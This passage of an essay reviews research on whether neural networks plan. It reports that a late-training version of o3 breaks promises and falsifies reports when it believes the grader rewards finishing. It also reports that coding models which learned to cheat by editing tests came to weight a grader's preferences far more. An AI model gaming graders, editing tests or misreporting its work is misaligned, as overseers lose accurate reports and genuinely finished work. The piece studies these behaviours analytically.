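| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled in the early version and rose nearly 70-fold in the late one. The same pattern held when the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

This adds evidence that the Sokoban experiments lacked, because the researchers changed the standard of success rather than the plan, and the model's choice changed with it. In one published example, the late version notes that leadership wants honesty, predicts that its code would fail the grader's tests if it kept its promise, and chooses to break the promise. But the researchers selected that example, and the measurements do not show that the model compares options, because a simple tendency to do what the grader favours would produce the same numbers.

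The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The models did not always recall the invented facts when they were relevant, and the extra training may have changed more than their beliefs. The method also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The result is almost the reverse of the contraception example. People generally do not care about the criterion by which selection shaped them, whereas the later versions of o3 seem to have become more attentive to the criterion that was shaping them. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but a language model can learn a good deal about graders. Pleasing the grader also works in many environments, so varied training should favour it.

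### Bundles of heuristics

A competing interpretation is that networks contain only a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each apply in certain situations, and no real search. Behaviour that looks like planning would come from many of these rules acting together.

Much of the evidence fits this reading. The chess network's early layers often favour greedy captures and its later layers favour checks, as we would expect if it applied one rule of thumb after another. The preference for safety that overrides its look-ahead is another such rule, usually sound but wrong when a sacrifice wins. Most of the language models could produce rhymes by looking back at the word they had to match. Hanna and Ameisen think language models learn to plan one common task at a time, and Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions rely on different attention heads.

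Heuristics about the current position do not explain why changing the square of a later move affects the chess network's first move so strongly. They also do not explain why the Sokoban network plans better when it has more time, or why it could solve a much larger board after the researchers strengthened the weights that extend its paths. Rules about particular situations could not explain why o3 followed a preference for single quotation marks, because the researchers had just made that preference up.

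Højmark and colleagues tested the last point on models that another group had trained on coding tasks, where the models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Learning such a narrow trick should not make a model give weight to a grader's taste in code. Yet in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The cheating models had apparently learned something more general than the trick, though the effect was much stronger in gpt-oss-120b.

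The two readings overlap, because a search can consist of simple rules. Each rule in the Sokoban network only extends a path by a square, erases a blocked path or suppresses a weaker one, but together the rules find routes through levels the network has never seen. A network can also combine search with separate habits, as rats do. In the chess network, the same training produced both the look-ahead and the caution that sometimes overrides it, so finding search inside a network is not enough to predict what it will do.
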